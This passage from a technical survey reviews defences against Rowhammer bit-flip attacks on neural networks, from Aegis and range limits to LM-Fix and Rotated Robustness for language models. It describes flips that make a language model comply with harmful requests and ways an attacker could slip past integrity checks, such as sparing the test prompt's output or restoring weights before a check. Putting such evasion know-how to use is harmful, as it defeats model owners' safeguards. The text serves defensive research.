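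*An Empirical Study of Aegis* (Saragih, Goel and colleagues, 2024), by four students at the University of Toronto, found weaknesses in the defence on MNIST digits. The digits were so easy to recognize that most left the ResNets through the early exits, which gives an attacker fewer places to target. Training the exits on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered images also protected all four networks against ProFlip better than Aegis's training on a damaged copy did. The differences were small for three of the networks, and the students didn't test an attacker who adapts to the defence.

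### Range limits and moving the weights

A simpler defence limits the values in the network. A program can reject any weight outside its layer's original range, or a modified ReLU can cap each neuron's output. Either should contain the damage from a flip in the top exponent bit. An attacker who knows the weight limit can choose flips that stay within it, as *SBFA* did when it ruined language models with a single flip.

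In quantized networks, the number format already limits the values weights can take, but tightening that limit can make some attacks easier. Wang and colleagues found that the Targeted Bit Trojan needed 50 bit flips in a network with binary weights to match the success it had with 206 in the ordinary version. Binary weights protect mainly against attacks that aim to ruin accuracy.

Other defences move the weights so that the attacker no longer knows where they are. *DNN-Defender* (2023) swaps vulnerable rows inside the memory chip, which reportedly makes a targeted attack no more effective than random flips, with no loss of accuracy. Northeastern University's *HammerDodger* shuffles the network's channels and checks its raw output scores for signs of tampering. Pranto and colleagues survey related designs that move data when the memory corrects an error in it, or block access to high-risk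 rows unless a program first sends an unlock command. Most of these defences need changes to the hardware or system software.

Reducing an attacker to random flips helps a lot when the weights are 8-bit integers, but far less with 32-bit floating-point weights, nearly half of which are erratic. An attacker who knows that the weights move can also choose to flip bits at random. ObfusBFA, another defence of this type, assumes that random flips do little harm, but Abumandour and colleagues found that random flips in high-precision numbers can do serious damage. Their finding undermines the assumption, though it doesn't come from an attack on a network whose weights move.

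### Combining checks with Hessian-aware training

A check that misses some flips should work better if each flip does less damage. Pranto and colleagues tested this by adding RADAR to networks with and without their Hessian-aware training, then flipping 15 bits:

| Network | Training | Accuracy after the flips | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Ordinary | 18.01% | 81.13% |
| ResNet-20 | Hessian-aware | 27.93% | 88.23% |
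| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.19% | 60.18% |
| ResNet-18 | Hessian-aware | 15.29% | 64.88% |

The Hessian-aware networks recovered 5 to 7 points more accuracy than the ordinary ones. However, the paper describes the flips as random, and 15 random flips would hardly affect an 8-bit ResNet-18. The 18.01 percent figure also matches RADAR's original result for ten chosen flips. The ordinary and Hessian-aware networks may therefore not have undergone the same attack.

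The results with decoys are clearer. An ordinary ResNet50 with 150 decoy neurons lost more than 10 percent of its accuracy after an average of 17 flips. With Hessian-aware training, the same loss took 31 flips with 150 decoys and 16 with 30. Using fewer decoys cut the running time from 0.84 to 0.37 seconds and the extra storage from 99 to 34 kilobytes. Across the three networks in this test, Hessian-aware training reduced the number of decoys needed by 60 to 80 percent. Pranto and colleagues don't report a test against an attacker who tries to avoid the decoys.

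### Defences for language models

Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, check a language model by running it. After each answer, the model processes a fixed test prompt, and a program compares the output of its last layer with a stored reference. The user receives the answer only if the two match exactly. The reference takes up less than a kilobyte. A longer test prompt detects more flips but takes more time, as measurements on ten models with 1 to 30 billion weights show:

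| Length of test prompt | Single random flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits of the weights and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. LM-Fix can also repair up to 50 weights per layer by solving equations based on stored outputs. This takes 1.9 to 5 percent more memory but is over 100 times as fast as reloading the model. On a Llama model with 3 billion weights, LM-Fix detected and repaired every tested case of two attacks that use 5 to 25 flips to make the model comply with harmful requests.

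Neither attack was designed to evade the check. An attacker who knows the test prompt could look for flips that damage other answers but leave the output for that prompt unchanged. This might be easy in mixture-of-experts models, because flips in experts that the test prompt never activates don't affect its output. Changing the prompt regularly would help, but would require calculating new references from a clean copy.

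*Rotated Robustness* describes a defence that spreads outlier values over many channels and needs no reference or retraining. On an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, it slowed prompt reading by 5.2 to 14.1 percent and token generation by 0.5 to 9.8 percent. It added less than 0.6 percent to storage. In a test with an attacker who knew the full defence, recreating the effect of a known single-bit failure took thousands of flips. A different failure might need fewer, although progressive bit search was no more effective against the protected weights than against any competing defence. The method covers only the 8-bit weights of the main layers, not scale factors, word embeddings or normalization weights.

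### Whether the check is fast enough and the reference safe

Checking the weights before each answer leaves an attacker much less opportunity than checking every few minutes, which would let some corrupted answers through. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that longer intervals can also be safe because Rowhammer is slow, citing about 30 hours per memory bank to find a useful flip on a GPU. But most of that time goes into mapping the weak cells in advance, and after that step *DeepHammer* took only about a minute to ruin one network.

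Rowhammer flips persist, so a later check can find them. But an attacker who can write to memory freely, for example by controlling the GPU's page tables, could change a weight, wait for the model to calculate an answer, and restore the weight before the check. RADAR and SILK avoid this gap because they check the weights as the processor loads them.

The reference also has to be out of the attacker's reach. Li and colleagues assume that RADAR's signatures and key are safe in on-chip memory and that the attacker can't corrupt the operating system. Liu and colleagues put the clean decoy weights in a protected area such as Intel's SGX. If a defence keeps its reference in ordinary GPU memory, an attacker who controls the page tables can overwrite it along with the weights. An attacker who takes over the host computer could also switch off any check that runs there as ordinary software.

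Some attacks leave the weights untouched, such as the one that altered Nvidia's cuBLAS library. A test prompt would probably reveal that change, because processing it runs the same code. Compiled networks have a similar weakness. *BitShield* found that defences designed for models in frameworks such as PyTorch didn't protect compiled networks, and proposed a defence for them. An owner could send test prompts from a separate machine and keep the reference outputs there. However, an attacker in full control of the server could recognize a fixed prompt and use a clean copy of the model to answer it.
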